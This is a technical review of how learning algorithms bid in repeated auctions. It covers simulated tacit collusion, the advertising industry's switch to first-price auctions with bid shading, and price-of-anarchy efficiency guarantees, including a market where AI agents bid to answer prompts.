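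The result depends on how the software uses the information. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that a more sophisticated algorithm could store its rival's recent bids and learn to take turns winning. In that case, the same information could help bidders keep prices low.

### Which settings matter most

To test how far such results depend on the details of the simulation, Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied many settings at once, in balanced combinations that allow a separate estimate of each setting's effect. The experiments on learning algorithms included 2,176 runs of up to 100,000 auctions each. In the largest experiment, which had 1,024 runs, Q-learning bidders always valued the item at 1, and revenue averaged about 0.82 over the last 1,000 auctions of each run.

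| Change in setting | Effect on average revenue | Effect on standard deviation of winning bids |
|---|---|---|
| Four bidders instead of two | +0.17 | −0.043 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0 | −0.09 | +0.026 |
| Updating only the chosen bid instead of all bids | +0.07 | −0.022 |
| Reserve price of 0.5 instead of none | +0.05 | −0.036 |
| First-price instead of second-price | Not significant | Not significant |

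More bidders and a reserve price raised revenue and made winning bids steadier. Rawat also measured how long average revenue took to settle within 5% of its final level. The number of bidders accounted for more of the variation in that time than any other setting.

The exploration rule mattered little. Rawat compared occasionally trying a random bid with Boltzmann exploration, which chooses every bid at random but favors bids with higher estimated payoffs. The choice between them had no significant direct effect on volatility and was not among the ten largest effects on revenue.

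Rawat's results conflict with those of Banchio and Skrzypacz in two ways. Banchio and Skrzypacz found a large gap between the auction rules, but Rawat found almost none. Rawat's results also imply higher first-price revenue. Adding up the ten largest effects for the settings closest to Banchio and Skrzypacz's (two patient bidders without memory, no reserve price, and updates to the chosen bid only) gives revenue of about 0.6 under either rule, far above their first-price average of 0.24. This sum is approximate because it leaves out smaller effects and combinations of three or more settings.

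The amount of experimentation is a likely reason for the difference. Under the main schedule in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, a bidder makes only about 125 random bids in a million auctions, although optimistic starting estimates also make it try many bids early on. In Rawat's runs, a bidder made about 45,000 random bids, starting with only random bids and steadily reducing their share. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) summarizes price-setting simulations that are consistent with this explanation, in which Q-learners that experimented enough did not collude. But Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price bids stayed low even when they raised ε tenfold, so experimentation may not be the whole explanation.

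Results also conflict on updating all bids, which restored competition in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations but was associated with lower revenue in Rawat's. Most of that revenue difference came from second-price auctions, and the estimated loss in first-price auctions alone was only about 0.03. Even so, minimum-bid-to-win feedback may help only software that would otherwise be stuck at low bids.

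Rawat's other experiments gave bidders new values in every auction. In equilibrium, the seller would still earn the same on average under both rules. One experiment used Q-learning, and the others used LinUCB and Thompson sampling, which estimate each bid's immediate profit from what the bidder knows beforehand. LinUCB favors bids whose profit is still uncertain, while Thompson sampling draws at random from the plausible estimates.

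| Algorithm | Values | Revenue with four bidders instead of two | Revenue with first-price instead of second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Fixed | +21% | Not significant |
| Q-learning | Changing | +24% | −12% |
| LinUCB | Changing | +57% | −21% |
| Thompson sampling | Changing | +21% | −9% |

The percentages are shares of each experiment's average revenue. First-price auctions earned less than second-price auctions whenever values changed, but the shortfall was much smaller than the three-quarters in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations. For Q-learning, the shortfall appeared only late in the run. Over all 100,000 auctions, revenue averaged 0.546 under the first-price rule and 0.521 under the second-price rule, a difference that was not statistically significant.

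When values changed, winning bids varied more in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions under Q-learning, but less under the other two algorithms. This doesn't show which auction has steadier prices, because the winner of a second-price auction pays its rival's bid rather than its own.

Letting Q-learners see the previous winning bid also had mixed effects. It raised revenue by about 0.04 on average when values were fixed but lowered it by about 0.10 when values changed. The warning that more information could backfire is therefore plausible, although Rawat did not test whether the bidders were coordinating.

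### When bidders value the item differently

When bidders value an item differently, bid suppression can misallocate it if the low bids tie, because the lower-value bidder then wins some rounds. Banchio and Skrzypacz did not simulate unequal values, and they consider their effect the most interesting question they left open.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024) gave advertisers different values. Up to five advertisers competed for several ad slots, using either Q-learning or a neural network. The auctions used either VCG or the generalized second-price rule, under which each advertiser pays the next bid below its own. Bids tended to be low under both rules, even though VCG rewards truthful bidding. Second-price rules therefore don't always protect against bid suppression.

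When the algorithms had more information about the auction, the allocation became more efficient but the seller earned less. When Decarolis and colleagues added an advertiser that did not bid strategically, the allocation was fully efficient in every run. They did not test first-price auctions, so they can't show how much value the algorithms would lose there.

### Whether this is collusion

Some researchers use "collusion" for any outcome in which learning algorithms make prices less competitive, while others reserve it for strategies that reward cooperation and punish bidders who deviate. Banchio and Skrzypacz describe the low bids they found as tacit collusion, which is different from deliberate coordination among bidders. Their bidders kept no record of past bids, so they could not learn to punish a particular bid.

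The distinction matters legally because US and European competition law require evidence of an agreement or concerted practice. Rawat reports that no jurisdiction has penalized independent learning algorithms for reaching such outcomes.

Most of the evidence on punishment comes from simulated sellers that set prices, not from auctions. In a 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers that stored each other's last price, and both learned to charge more than the competitive level. When one seller was forced to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to the high level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned punishment.

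Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and then froze their strategies to examine them. They confirmed that a one-period price cut did not pay in 92% of pairs. But several other tests count against the punishment interpretation:

- A forced price increase set off the same response as a price cut.
- When the sellers faced a program that would cooperate until someone undercut it and then punish forever, 77% undercut it within four periods.
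- A seller that planned the best possible series of prices against its frozen partner could raise its profit by 17.5% on average.
- When sellers from different pairs met, their prices rose above the competitive level by 80% less than before.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the sellers had stopped trying deviations that would have been profitable. A profitable deviation was also available at the low bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, where either bidder could gain immediately by bidding one step higher.

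Other algorithms may learn real punishments. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a more advanced learning algorithm that can choose any price instead of one from a short list. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. This is limited evidence of real punishments, because most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs passed a similar test and still had profitable longer deviations.

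In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove that two sellers in a standard symmetric market almost always end up charging close to the competitive price if both use algorithms that learn to avoid any action that another action has almost always beaten. This class includes multiplicative weights and all algorithms with low swap regret, but not every algorithm with low ordinary regret. Q-learning is outside this class because it can accept a lower profit now for higher profits later.

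Their proof does not carry over directly to Banchio and Skrzypacz's auction. It eliminates prices that do worse than some alternative whatever the rival charges. No bid in the auction can be eliminated this way, because a low bid and a slightly higher one both earn zero if the rival bids more than either. The closest result for auctions is the theorem of Deng and colleagues in the previous section, under which two mean-based bidders with the same fixed value end up bidding within two steps of that value.

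Differences between competitors can also weaken coordination. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had large language models set prices in a simulated market.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient model and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
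| One patient model and one Q-learner with a frozen strategy | 2% |
| Two patient models of different sizes | 21% |

A difference in size between the models did not keep prices down, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Adding competitors did not lower prices steadily either. Three patient models charged 36% above the competitive level, four charged 11% and five charged 3%.

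If auctions work the same way, simulations of identical bidders will overstate suppression in markets where advertisers use different software. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) also cautions that Banchio and Skrzypacz's result comes from specific Q-learning bidders that are all alike. But many advertisers use bidding tools from the same platform, so their software may be more alike than the advertisers themselves.

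## Adapting to changing competition in display advertising

In display advertising, each showing of an ad is called an impression, and bids are usually in dollars per thousand impressions. Advertisers bid through firms called demand-side platforms, whose software has only milliseconds to respond while the page loads.

In a first-price auction, an advertiser's best bid keeps changing because rivals' bids vary with the hour, the day of the week and their bidding software. Bidders that adapt at different speeds will shade their bids below their values by different amounts, so an impression can go to an advertiser that values it less than a rival does.

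Suppose A values an impression at 10, B values it at 8, and both are still bidding their values when an exchange switches from second-price to first-price rules. If A adapts first and bids 7, it loses to B. If B adapts first, A still wins but pays 10. So when bids need to fall, a difference in speed causes misallocation only if the higher-value bidder adapts faster.

### How bid-shading software works

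Bid-shading software estimates the chance of winning at each possible bid, then chooses the bid with the highest expected profit, (v − b) × (chance of winning). The table shows this calculation for a value of $6 in a quiet market and in a busy one, where every rival bids $1 more.

| Bid | Chance of winning, quiet market | Expected profit, quiet market | Chance of winning, busy market | Expected profit, busy market |
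|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | $0.50 | 0% | $0 |
| $2 | 35% | $1.40 | 10% | $0.40 |
| $3 | 60% | $1.80 | 35% | $1.05 |
| $4 | 75% | $1.50 | 60% | $1.20 |
| $5 | 85% | $0.85 | 75% | $0.75 |

The best bid is $3 in the quiet market and $4 in the busy one. Software that still uses quiet-market estimates after the market gets busy will bid $3 and win 35% of auctions instead of 60%. If it makes the opposite error, it bids $4 in a quiet market and wins more often, but earns $1.50 instead of $1.80.

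Estimating a bid's chance of winning is the hard part. In *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023) explain why a bidder can't just look up how often its past bids won. Suppose the software bids $2 for ordinary visitors and $4 for visitors every advertiser wants, and each bid wins half the time. A $2 bid for one of the sought-after visitors would win much less than half the time, because rivals bid more for those visitors too. The bidder has to try different bids for the same kind of visitor, or find out what its rivals bid.

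### How closely software can follow its rivals

Bidding software also needs a rule for how much history to use. Suppose a bidder values each impression at 10, and the highest rival bid is 4 for 1,000 rounds and then 7 for the next 1,000. By round 1,000, bidding just above 4 would have earned about 6,000, and bidding just above 7 about 3,000. A bidder that always chooses the bid that would have earned the most so far keeps bidding just above 4 and loses all of the next 1,000 auctions. If the rival's value is 8, each of those impressions goes to a bidder who values it a fifth less.

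This bidder has almost no regret, because no single fixed bid would have earned more than the 6,000 or so it earned over the 2,000 rounds. But a bidder that adjusted its bid when competition changed would have earned about 9,000. Low regret, the standard used in most convergence results for learning algorithms, is therefore a weak guarantee when competition shifts.

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions*, use a stricter standard called dynamic regret, which compares the bidder's profit with what the best bid in each separate round would have earned. They assume that the bidder learns the highest rival bid after every auction, and they scale values and bids to lie between 0 and 1. If m_t is the highest rival bid in round t, the total movement in competition over T rounds is

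V = |m₂ − m₁| + |m₃ − m₂| + … + |m_T − m_{T−1}|.

Their algorithm keeps dynamic regret to about √(T × V), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth. Dividing by T gives an average loss per round of about √(V/T), the square root of the average movement. If the highest rival bid moves by 0.01 per round on average, the loss is about 0.1. For the loss to fall to about 0.01, the average movement must fall by a factor of 100, to 0.0001.

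The loss is so much larger than the movement because bidding a cent too little loses the whole profit, while bidding a cent too much costs only a cent. In learning problems where small errors always cause small losses, the corresponding lower limit on the average loss is the average movement, or 0.0001 in the first example.

Rare, abrupt changes are easier to handle. Hu and colleagues show that an algorithm can also keep dynamic regret roughly proportional to the number of times the highest rival bid changes. With 100 changes in a million rounds, the average loss per round is on the order of 0.0001, however large the jumps are. If the highest rival bid moves substantially in every round, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss will shrink.

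The algorithm divides the rounds into batches and starts learning afresh in each one to discard outdated results. Within a batch, it assumes each round will resemble the previous one. In simulations against rivals that adjusted their bids to stay within budgets, it earned more than two standard algorithms, one of them a form of multiplicative weights. Its advantage was greatest when the rivals' budgets were small. These results concern one bidder's profit, so they don't show how often the highest-value bidder wins.

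### The switch from second-price to first-price

Rule changes at display advertising exchanges provided a practical test of these ideas. Most exchanges had used second-price auctions, though not always pure ones. In the trade-press column *Auction Mechanics*, Cotarmanac'h, a director at the advertising company Criteo, describes exchanges that set a "dynamic floor", a reserve price that made winners pay more than the next bid. Some buyers responded by bidding less than the ad space was worth to them.

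Exchanges began moving openly to first-price rules around 2017, partly because publishers had started comparing offers from several exchanges at once, which favored exchanges that passed on the full winning bid. *First-Price Auctions Are Driving Up Ad Prices* (Benes, 2018) cites figures from the demand-side platform Getintent, which found that first-price auctions accounted for 5.8% of the impressions it analyzed in December 2017 and 43.3% in March 2018. Because the samples come from one company, they are only a rough guide to the speed of the change.

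On 6 March 2019, Google announced in *Simplifying programmatic* (Cox, 2019) that its Ad Manager would switch to first-price auctions. The stated reason was that a single ad could pass through several auctions with different rules, which made it hard for advertisers to know what to bid. Digiday gave 10 September as the date of the switch. According to AdExchanger's *Google switches to first price auction*, most exchanges had already switched by the time of Google's announcement, and buying platforms, including Google's own, were using bid-shading software.

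Google also told buyers that after each auction closed, they would receive the minimum bid needed to win it. Separately, it said it planned to require all its partners to share and receive bid data, which had been optional. This feedback makes it much easier to estimate the chance of winning, and it also restored competition in some of the simulations described earlier.

Early trade press reports suggested that first-price auctions were expensive for advertisers. Benes describes a test by the advertising agency Hearts & Science, which bought ads on 15 publishers' websites for three weeks in 2018. Prices were 59% higher in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions, and still 54% higher with a bid-shading tool. In *The move to first price cannot cure what ails programmatic auctions*, Hearts & Science concluded that first-price auctions raise costs even with measures such as bid shading.

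The test is weak evidence about the effect of the rules, because the impressions sold under the two formats may have differed in quality. The shading tool was also crude, because it aimed for a price between the highest and second-highest bids instead of maximizing profit. Digiday's *Bid shading is losing favor with wary advertisers* reports that buyers welcomed such tools when they arrived in 2017 but later began to question them.

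### Prices rose, then fell back

*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) had a better comparison because publishers on one exchange switched to first-price rules at different times. It compared prices at publishers that had just switched with those at publishers that had not. The price per impression rose by 35% to 75% immediately after a switch. In the later switches, the increase faded over time.

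Goke and colleagues interpret the jump in prices as bidders shading their bids too little, and the decline as bidders learning. According to Alcobendas and Zeithammer's summary of Goke and colleagues' results, prices generally returned to their old level after about 60 days, and faster in auctions that switched more recently. The faster return is consistent with bidders having already gained experience elsewhere.

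The study would understate the jump in prices if advertisers moved money from publishers that had switched to those that had not, because prices would then have risen at the second group too. It also measures only prices and volumes, so even if prices returned to their old level, the same advertisers may not have been winning again.

Alcobendas and Zeithammer found a similar pattern on another platform, which switched all at once in early 2019. They compared a large US website with the same publisher's sites in countries where the switch came later. Prices and revenue on the US site rose at first but returned to the level predicted under second-price rules by about the fifth week. The increase in revenue was statistically significant only in the second and third weeks.

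### Some bidders hardly adapted

Alcobendas and Zeithammer then looked at individual bids to see whether learning explained the decline. They followed 19 million bids for 11 long-running ads from four large bidders, from one month before the switch to three months after it. Each ad kept competing for the same position on the same publisher's site. The table shows averages across the ads, as a percentage of their level in the month before the switch.

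| | First month after | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Price per impression | 134% | 137% | 134% |
| Auctions entered | 201% | 198% | 96% |
| Auctions won | 211% | 262% | 153% |

Bids fell by only about 5%, and the price these advertisers paid rose by about 35% and stayed there. To test whether they were shading too little, Alcobendas and Zeithammer worked out the lowest value that could justify each bid. They assumed only that the bidder preferred its bid to any lower one, which requires

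v > b + s × G(b − s) / [G(b) − G(b − s)]

for every possible cut s, where G(b) is the chance of winning with bid b. In the quiet market from the earlier table, a bid of $3 beats a bid of $2 only if the impression is worth more than 3 + 1 × 0.35/0.25 = $4.40. A bidder that values it at $4 and bids $3 has shaded by a quarter, but it would earn more by bidding $2.

To estimate G, they used the highest rival bids from auctions held within a few hours of each other in which the same advertiser had made a similar bid. This avoids judging a lower bid by its results in less competitive auctions. They took the advertiser's average bid before the switch as its value.

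After the switch to first-price auctions, the average bidder acted as if an impression had become about 30% more valuable. Bidders shaded their bids too little on 8 of the 11 ads and showed no sign of improvement over three months. The problem extended beyond a single unsophisticated firm. One bidder cut its bids by about 30% on one ad, which seems to have been enough, but raised them by 24% on another in the first month.

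Rising values probably don't explain the excess, because bids showed no general upward trend after the first week. The choice of baseline matters more. When Alcobendas and Zeithammer used the highest weekly average bid before the switch as the value, bids for five ads still exceeded it by at least 10% in every week, and bids for two more did so in over half the weeks. If buyers had also bid below their values before the switch, as Cotarmanac'h says some did, the true excess would be even smaller. For example, if those earlier bids were 10% below value, an apparent excess of 30% would be a true excess of 17%.

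Prices across the site fell back within about five weeks, even though these bidders kept overpaying for at least three months. Other bidders must have adjusted, perhaps by shading their bids more or by moving their money to other publishers. The decline in average prices that Goke and colleagues observed therefore does not prove that every bidder learned.

This is also the closest the field evidence comes to showing misallocation. In the third month, the 11 ads entered slightly fewer auctions than before the switch but won 53% more. If the ads beat advertisers that valued the impressions more but shaded their bids correctly, value was lost. If those advertisers had left the site, the loss is harder to judge, because they may have bought equally valuable impressions elsewhere. Alcobendas and Zeithammer think departures are more plausible, but they did not estimate rivals' values.

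Long-running ads are not typical, and many bidders in early 2019 ignored the reserve price, which bidders now routinely take into account. The results therefore show how slowly bidders adapted at the time, not how well current software performs. They also cast doubt on short trials of a new auction rule. Google tested first-price auctions on 10% of its inventory for several months, and Alcobendas and Zeithammer warn that such a test can greatly overstate long-run revenue if bidders need more time than the test allows to adapt.

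### What a shared lag does to revenue

Even bidders that all learn at the same speed can move revenue away from its equilibrium level if the market keeps changing. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2026), in *Time-Varyingness in Auction Breaks Revenue Equivalence*, model bidders whose values are evenly spread over a range that shifts over time. In equilibrium, with n bidders, each bids

b = L + (n − 1)(v − L) / n,

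where L is the bottom of the range. Bidders do not observe L and have to keep adjusting their estimate of it in the direction that raises their profit.

Suppose two bidders have values between $2 and $4 on quiet days and between $4 and $10 on busy days. The equilibrium bid is halfway between the bidder's value and L, the lowest possible value. When a busy day begins, the bidders still act as if L were $2, so they bid $1 too little. When the next quiet day begins, they still act as if L were $4 and bid $1 too much.

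Bids stay too low for longer than they stay too high, so the errors do not cancel out, and the seller earns less than in a second-price auction, where bidders can always bid their values. Bidders learn more slowly when values are widely spread, as they are on busy days, because raising a bid slightly overtakes fewer rivals and correcting the error therefore adds less profit. In the model's equations, the error in this example takes three times as long to shrink on busy days as on quiet ones.

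Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this happens whenever higher values come with a wider spread. If the spread narrows as values rise, the first-price auction earns more. They have not yet checked which case fits real advertising data. Because all their bidders make the same error at the same time, the highest-value bidder still wins every auction, and the lag only moves money between the bidders and the seller. If bidders had different lags, the item could also go to someone who values it less, but the model does not cover that case.

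### Bidders that maximize return on investment

Revenue can differ between the two rules even in a stable market where everyone has finished learning, because many advertisers don't aim for the largest profit. They give a demand-side platform a budget, do not expect any of it back, and compare platforms by return on investment. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, by Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, models a bidder that maximizes

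(chance of winning) × (v − price) / price.

Dividing by the price favors cheap wins. In the quiet market from the earlier table, a bid of $3 wins 60% of the time and earns a profit of 100% of the price when it wins, for an expected return of 0.60. A bid of $2 wins 35% of the time but earns 200%, for an expected return of 0.70. The best bid therefore falls from $3 to $2.

In a second-price auction, these bidders still do best to bid their values, since their bids don't affect what they pay. In a first-price auction, they shade their bids more than profit-maximizing bidders do. The table applies the paper's formulas to values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a reserve price of 0.05.

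| Bidders | First-price bid at a value of 0.8, maximizing profit | First-price bid at a value of 0.8, maximizing return | Average second-price revenue | Average first-price revenue when all maximize return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.18 | −45% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −22% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 | −6% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | −1% |

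The gap shrinks quickly as the number of bidders grows. This may be why neither field study found that prices settled well below their old level, although neither recorded what bidders were trying to maximize. Some exchanges reported large revenue losses after switching, but many other things changed at the same time.

Bichler and colleagues simulated three return-maximizing bidders over 10 million auctions to see whether software would learn these bids. The bidders used epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling or Exp3, a variant of multiplicative weights that uses only the bidder's own results. With all three algorithms, bids came close to equilibrium and first-price auctions raised less revenue than second-price auctions. Low revenue therefore does not by itself show that algorithms are colluding.

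An earlier version of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, from December 2024, called algorithmic collusion the exception. It reproduced Banchio and Skrzypacz's low bids but found that they did not persist when the Q-learning bidders had different settings or faced other algorithms. The published version limits its conclusion to the stable market it simulates. Its simulations do not show that collusion is unlikely in real markets, where demand, rivals and budgets keep changing.

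When all bidders maximize return and can bid any amount, higher values still lead to higher bids, so revenue is lower but there is no misallocation. Coarse bid steps can cause misallocation. If two such bidders can bid only in steps of 0.05, in equilibrium both bid the reserve price of 0.05 whatever their values. For a bidder with a value of 0.8, tying at 0.05 returns 15 times the price half the time, or 7.5 times on average, while bidding 0.10 wins every time but returns only 7 times the price. The price then stays at 0.05, but the winner is chosen at random, which loses nearly a quarter of the achievable value.

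## How much value is lost when the wrong bidder wins

In the examples so far, misallocation loses between nothing and about a quarter of the achievable value, but these examples don't show how large the loss can get in other markets. Theorists have therefore looked for limits on the loss that hold in every first-price auction.

They express these guarantees through the price of anarchy. For one equilibrium in one market, compute

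(average value of the winner) / (average highest value among the bidders).

The price of anarchy is the smallest this ratio can be for any number of bidders, any distribution of values and any equilibrium. If it were 0.9, no equilibrium could lose more than 10% of the achievable value. Payments don't affect the ratio, and an error lowers it more when the winner's value is further below the highest value. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, point out that when the highest value is 1, a winner with a value of 0.99 is very different from a winner with a value of 0.01.

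### The 63% guarantee

A high-value bidder can do badly only if its rivals bid high, in which case the seller does well. The basic guarantee quantifies this relationship.

Suppose the highest-value bidder has a fixed value v and earns u per round on average, and no fixed bid would have earned it more. A fixed bid of b earns v − b whenever it wins, so

(chance that b wins) ≤ u / (v − b).

If v is 1 and u is 0.2, for example, a bid of 0.5 can win at most 40% of the time. The highest rival bid must therefore be at least 0.5 in at least 60% of rounds. Adding up these limits over all bids from 0 to v − u, the point where the limit reaches 100%, gives

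average highest rival bid ≥ ∫₀ᵛ⁻ᵘ [1 − u/(v − b)] db = v − u − u ln(v/u).

The price is never below the highest rival bid, so

u + average price ≥ v − u ln(v/u).

The right side is smallest when u = v/e (about 37% of v), where it equals (1 − 1/e)v, or about 63% of v. The table shows the tradeoff for v = 1.

| Bidder's average profit | Lowest possible average price | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
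| 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

The sum is the highest-value bidder's profit plus the seller's revenue. The total value also includes the other bidders' profits. If those bidders have no regret, their profits can't be negative on average, because they could always bid zero. The auction therefore achieves at least 63% of the highest value.

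*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) states the same bound for equilibria in which values vary and each bidder knows only its own. Because a bidder then can't tell whether its value is the highest, the proof has to use a bid that every bidder could try. Trivedi and colleagues use a random bid b between 0 and 0.63v, where v is the bidder's value, drawn with density 1/(v − b). Winning with a bid of b earns v − b, which cancels the density. If the highest rival bid is p, the random bid therefore earns 0.63v − p on average, or nothing if p is above 0.63v. With a value of 1 and a highest rival bid of 0.30, it earns 0.33 on average.

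In equilibrium, every bidder earns at least what this random bid would earn. For the bidder with the highest value, that is at least 63% of its value, minus the price. The others earn at least zero. Adding the price, which goes to the seller, makes the total at least 63% of the highest value. The argument doesn't require values to be independent, so it also covers markets where everyone tends to value the same items highly. It does require bidders to maximize profit, so different bounds apply to value-maximizing bidders.

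### Why bidders need not settle

The calculation for a fixed value v requires only that the highest-value bidder has no regret, so the 63% guarantee holds even if prices cycle or jump forever. If that bidder has an average regret of r, the best fixed bid earns u + r instead of u, and the guarantee becomes 0.63v − r. When values change from round to round, each bidder needs low regret at each of its possible values, and all the bidders' regrets reduce the guarantee.

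This makes the guarantee more useful than one that applies only in equilibrium, since bidders may never reach one. According to *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (2024), even computing an approximate equilibrium of a first-price auction can be intractable. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026) cites a 2008 paper by Blum and colleagues that had already bounded welfare from regret alone for games in general.

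Low regret allows some misallocation that equilibrium rules out. When values are fixed and known, the highest-value bidder wins in every equilibrium. Feldman and colleagues give an example of a no-regret pattern in which bidder A, who values the item at 2, sometimes loses to bidder B, who values it at 1.

| Share of rounds | A's bid | B's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | Just above 0 | B |
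| 2% | 0.1 | Just above 0.1 | B |
| 3% | 0.5 | Just below 0.5 | A |
| 11% | 0.8 | Just below 0.8 | A |
| 19% | 0.9 | Just below 0.9 | A |
| 63% | 1 | Just below 1 | A |

B earns 0.038 per round, and its best fixed bid, just above 0.9, would earn 0.037. A earns 1.016 per round and would earn 1 by always bidding 1. Neither has any regret, yet B wins 4% of the rounds and the auction loses 2% of the achievable value. This pattern requires close coordination, because B must bid just above A in exactly the rounds when A bids least.

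Coordination of this kind can reduce the share of value achieved to 81% if no bidder bids above its value, and to 63% if bidders may do so. But *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* cautions that such worst cases may misrepresent the outcomes that learning algorithms reach.

### The bid cycle as a test

The Overture-style cycle, in which A values a click at $0.80 and B at $0.60, is a good test because its bids never settle. In the simplified one-slot version, each advertiser leads half the time, and the bids are spread evenly between $0.05 and $0.60. A fixed bid of b would therefore win with probability (b − 0.05)/0.55.

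| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per click in the cycle | $0.2375 | $0.1375 |
| Best fixed bid | $0.425 | $0.325 |
| Profit per click from that bid | $0.2557 | $0.1375 |
| Regret | $0.0182 | $0 |

B has no regret and A has a regret of about 1.8 cents a click, so the guarantee is 0.63 × $0.80 − $0.018, or about $0.49 a click. The cycle achieves $0.70, well above the guarantee.

Regret is a poor indicator of wasted value here, especially when the two bidders' values are close. In this example, if A's value exceeds B's by d dollars, the cycle wastes d/2 per click, but A's regret is only d²/2.2. With a difference of 5 cents, the cycle wastes 2.5 cents per click, while A's regret is about a tenth of a cent. Software that compares its past bids only with fixed alternatives would detect almost no benefit from ending the cycle.

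### Independent values

The 63% guarantee holds however bidders' values are correlated, but it rises when they are independent. For that case, earlier researchers had proved that equilibrium achieves at least 74.3% of the maximum possible value and had found an example in which it achieves only 86.9%. Jin and Lu closed the gap by proving that the exact worst case is 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%.

Part of the difficulty was that most first-price equilibria have no formula. Jin and Lu worked backwards from the bids instead. If Bₖ(b) is the probability that rival k bids below b, a bidder that chooses b in equilibrium must have a value of

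v = b + 1 / Σₖ [Bₖ′(b) / Bₖ(b)],

where the sum runs over its rivals. The sum measures how fast, in percentage terms, the chance of winning rises with the bid. When it rises slowly, the bidder shades heavily, so its value must be well above its bid. With a single rival whose bids are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, the sum is 1/b and the formula gives v = 2b, the familiar rule of bidding half one's value. Jin and Lu then transformed an arbitrary auction step by step, never making it more efficient, until they arrived at the worst case.

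In that worst case, one bidder always has a value of 1 and faces many weaker bidders. Each weaker bidder has a negligible chance of winning, but their combined chance is significant. About 54% of the time, none of them values the item at all. Otherwise, the highest value among them is at most 0.73.

The strong bidder can bid 0.46, which always wins and earns 0.54. It can also bid 0, which earns 1 but wins only when the item is worth nothing to the crowd, so it earns 0.54 on average. Every bid in between also averages 0.54. In equilibrium, the strong bidder bids at random over this range and bids 0 a quarter of the time. By Jin and Lu's formulas, the crowd then wins about a third of the auctions, with an average value of about 0.59, and the loss is 13.5%.

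The crowd causes a larger loss than a single rival with the same values would, because its members also compete with each other and so shade their bids less. Jin and Lu give a simpler example with one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The strong bidder again has a value of 1 and bids at random, this time between 0.50 and 0.75. A rival with a value of 0.75 bids 0.67 and wins 55% of the time. The rival wins a quarter of all auctions, but mostly when its value is high, so the loss is only about 3.7%. If the strong bidder's value is 2 instead of 1, it bids 1 every time and no value is lost.

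The table collects the guarantees for bidders that maximize profit.

| Bidders | Values | Guaranteed share of achievable value |
|---|---|---|
| In equilibrium | Fixed and known to all | 100% |
| In equilibrium | Independent, same distribution | 100% |
| In equilibrium | Independent, different distributions | 86.5% |
| In equilibrium | Correlated | 63% |
| Low regret, never bidding above value | Fixed | 81% |
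| Low regret, sometimes bidding above value | Fixed | 63% |

The 86.5% guarantee does not hold for bidders that merely have low regret. When values are fixed, which is a special case of independent values, low regret guarantees at most 81%.

### AI agents bidding for prompts

Trivedi and colleagues derive bounds for markets in which AI agents bid to answer users' prompts. These bounds also depend on how closely the best bidders compete.

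Suppose at least two agents always value a prompt at some fraction α or more of the average highest value. Competition between them keeps the price at or above that level, and the auction also achieves at least 63% of whatever value lies above it. The guarantee therefore rises to

(1 − 1/e) + α/e.

If the runner-up's value is always at least half the average highest value, the guarantee is 0.50 + 0.63 × 0.50, or about 82%. Trivedi and colleagues call this a competitive floor.

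Sometimes an agent has no serious rival, for example on an unusual prompt that only one model can answer. The guarantee then depends on how many agents usually reach the floor. If two agents reach 90% of the average highest value on at least 90% of prompts, the guarantee falls back to 63%, because each knows it may have no serious rival and can bid far below its value. With four such agents the guarantee is 74%, and with sixteen it is 84%.

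Trivedi and colleagues simulated such a market to estimate how much value it would lose. They used 110 language models and more than 30,000 prompts from EmbedLLM, a dataset of scored answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Each model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of answering correctly minus a cost that rose with its size. The researchers grouped the prompts into 20 clusters. Each bidder knew its own value and the prompt's cluster, but only the distribution of its rivals' values.

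The study computed two approximate equilibria. In the typical one, each model makes its most profitable bids. In the adverse one, each model makes the bids that waste the most value while earning at least 95% of its highest possible profit.

| How the market assigns prompts | Share of achievable value | Share on the method's worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.2% | 8.3% |
| To the single best model | 78.1% | 6.0% |
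| To the best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| First-price auction, adverse equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
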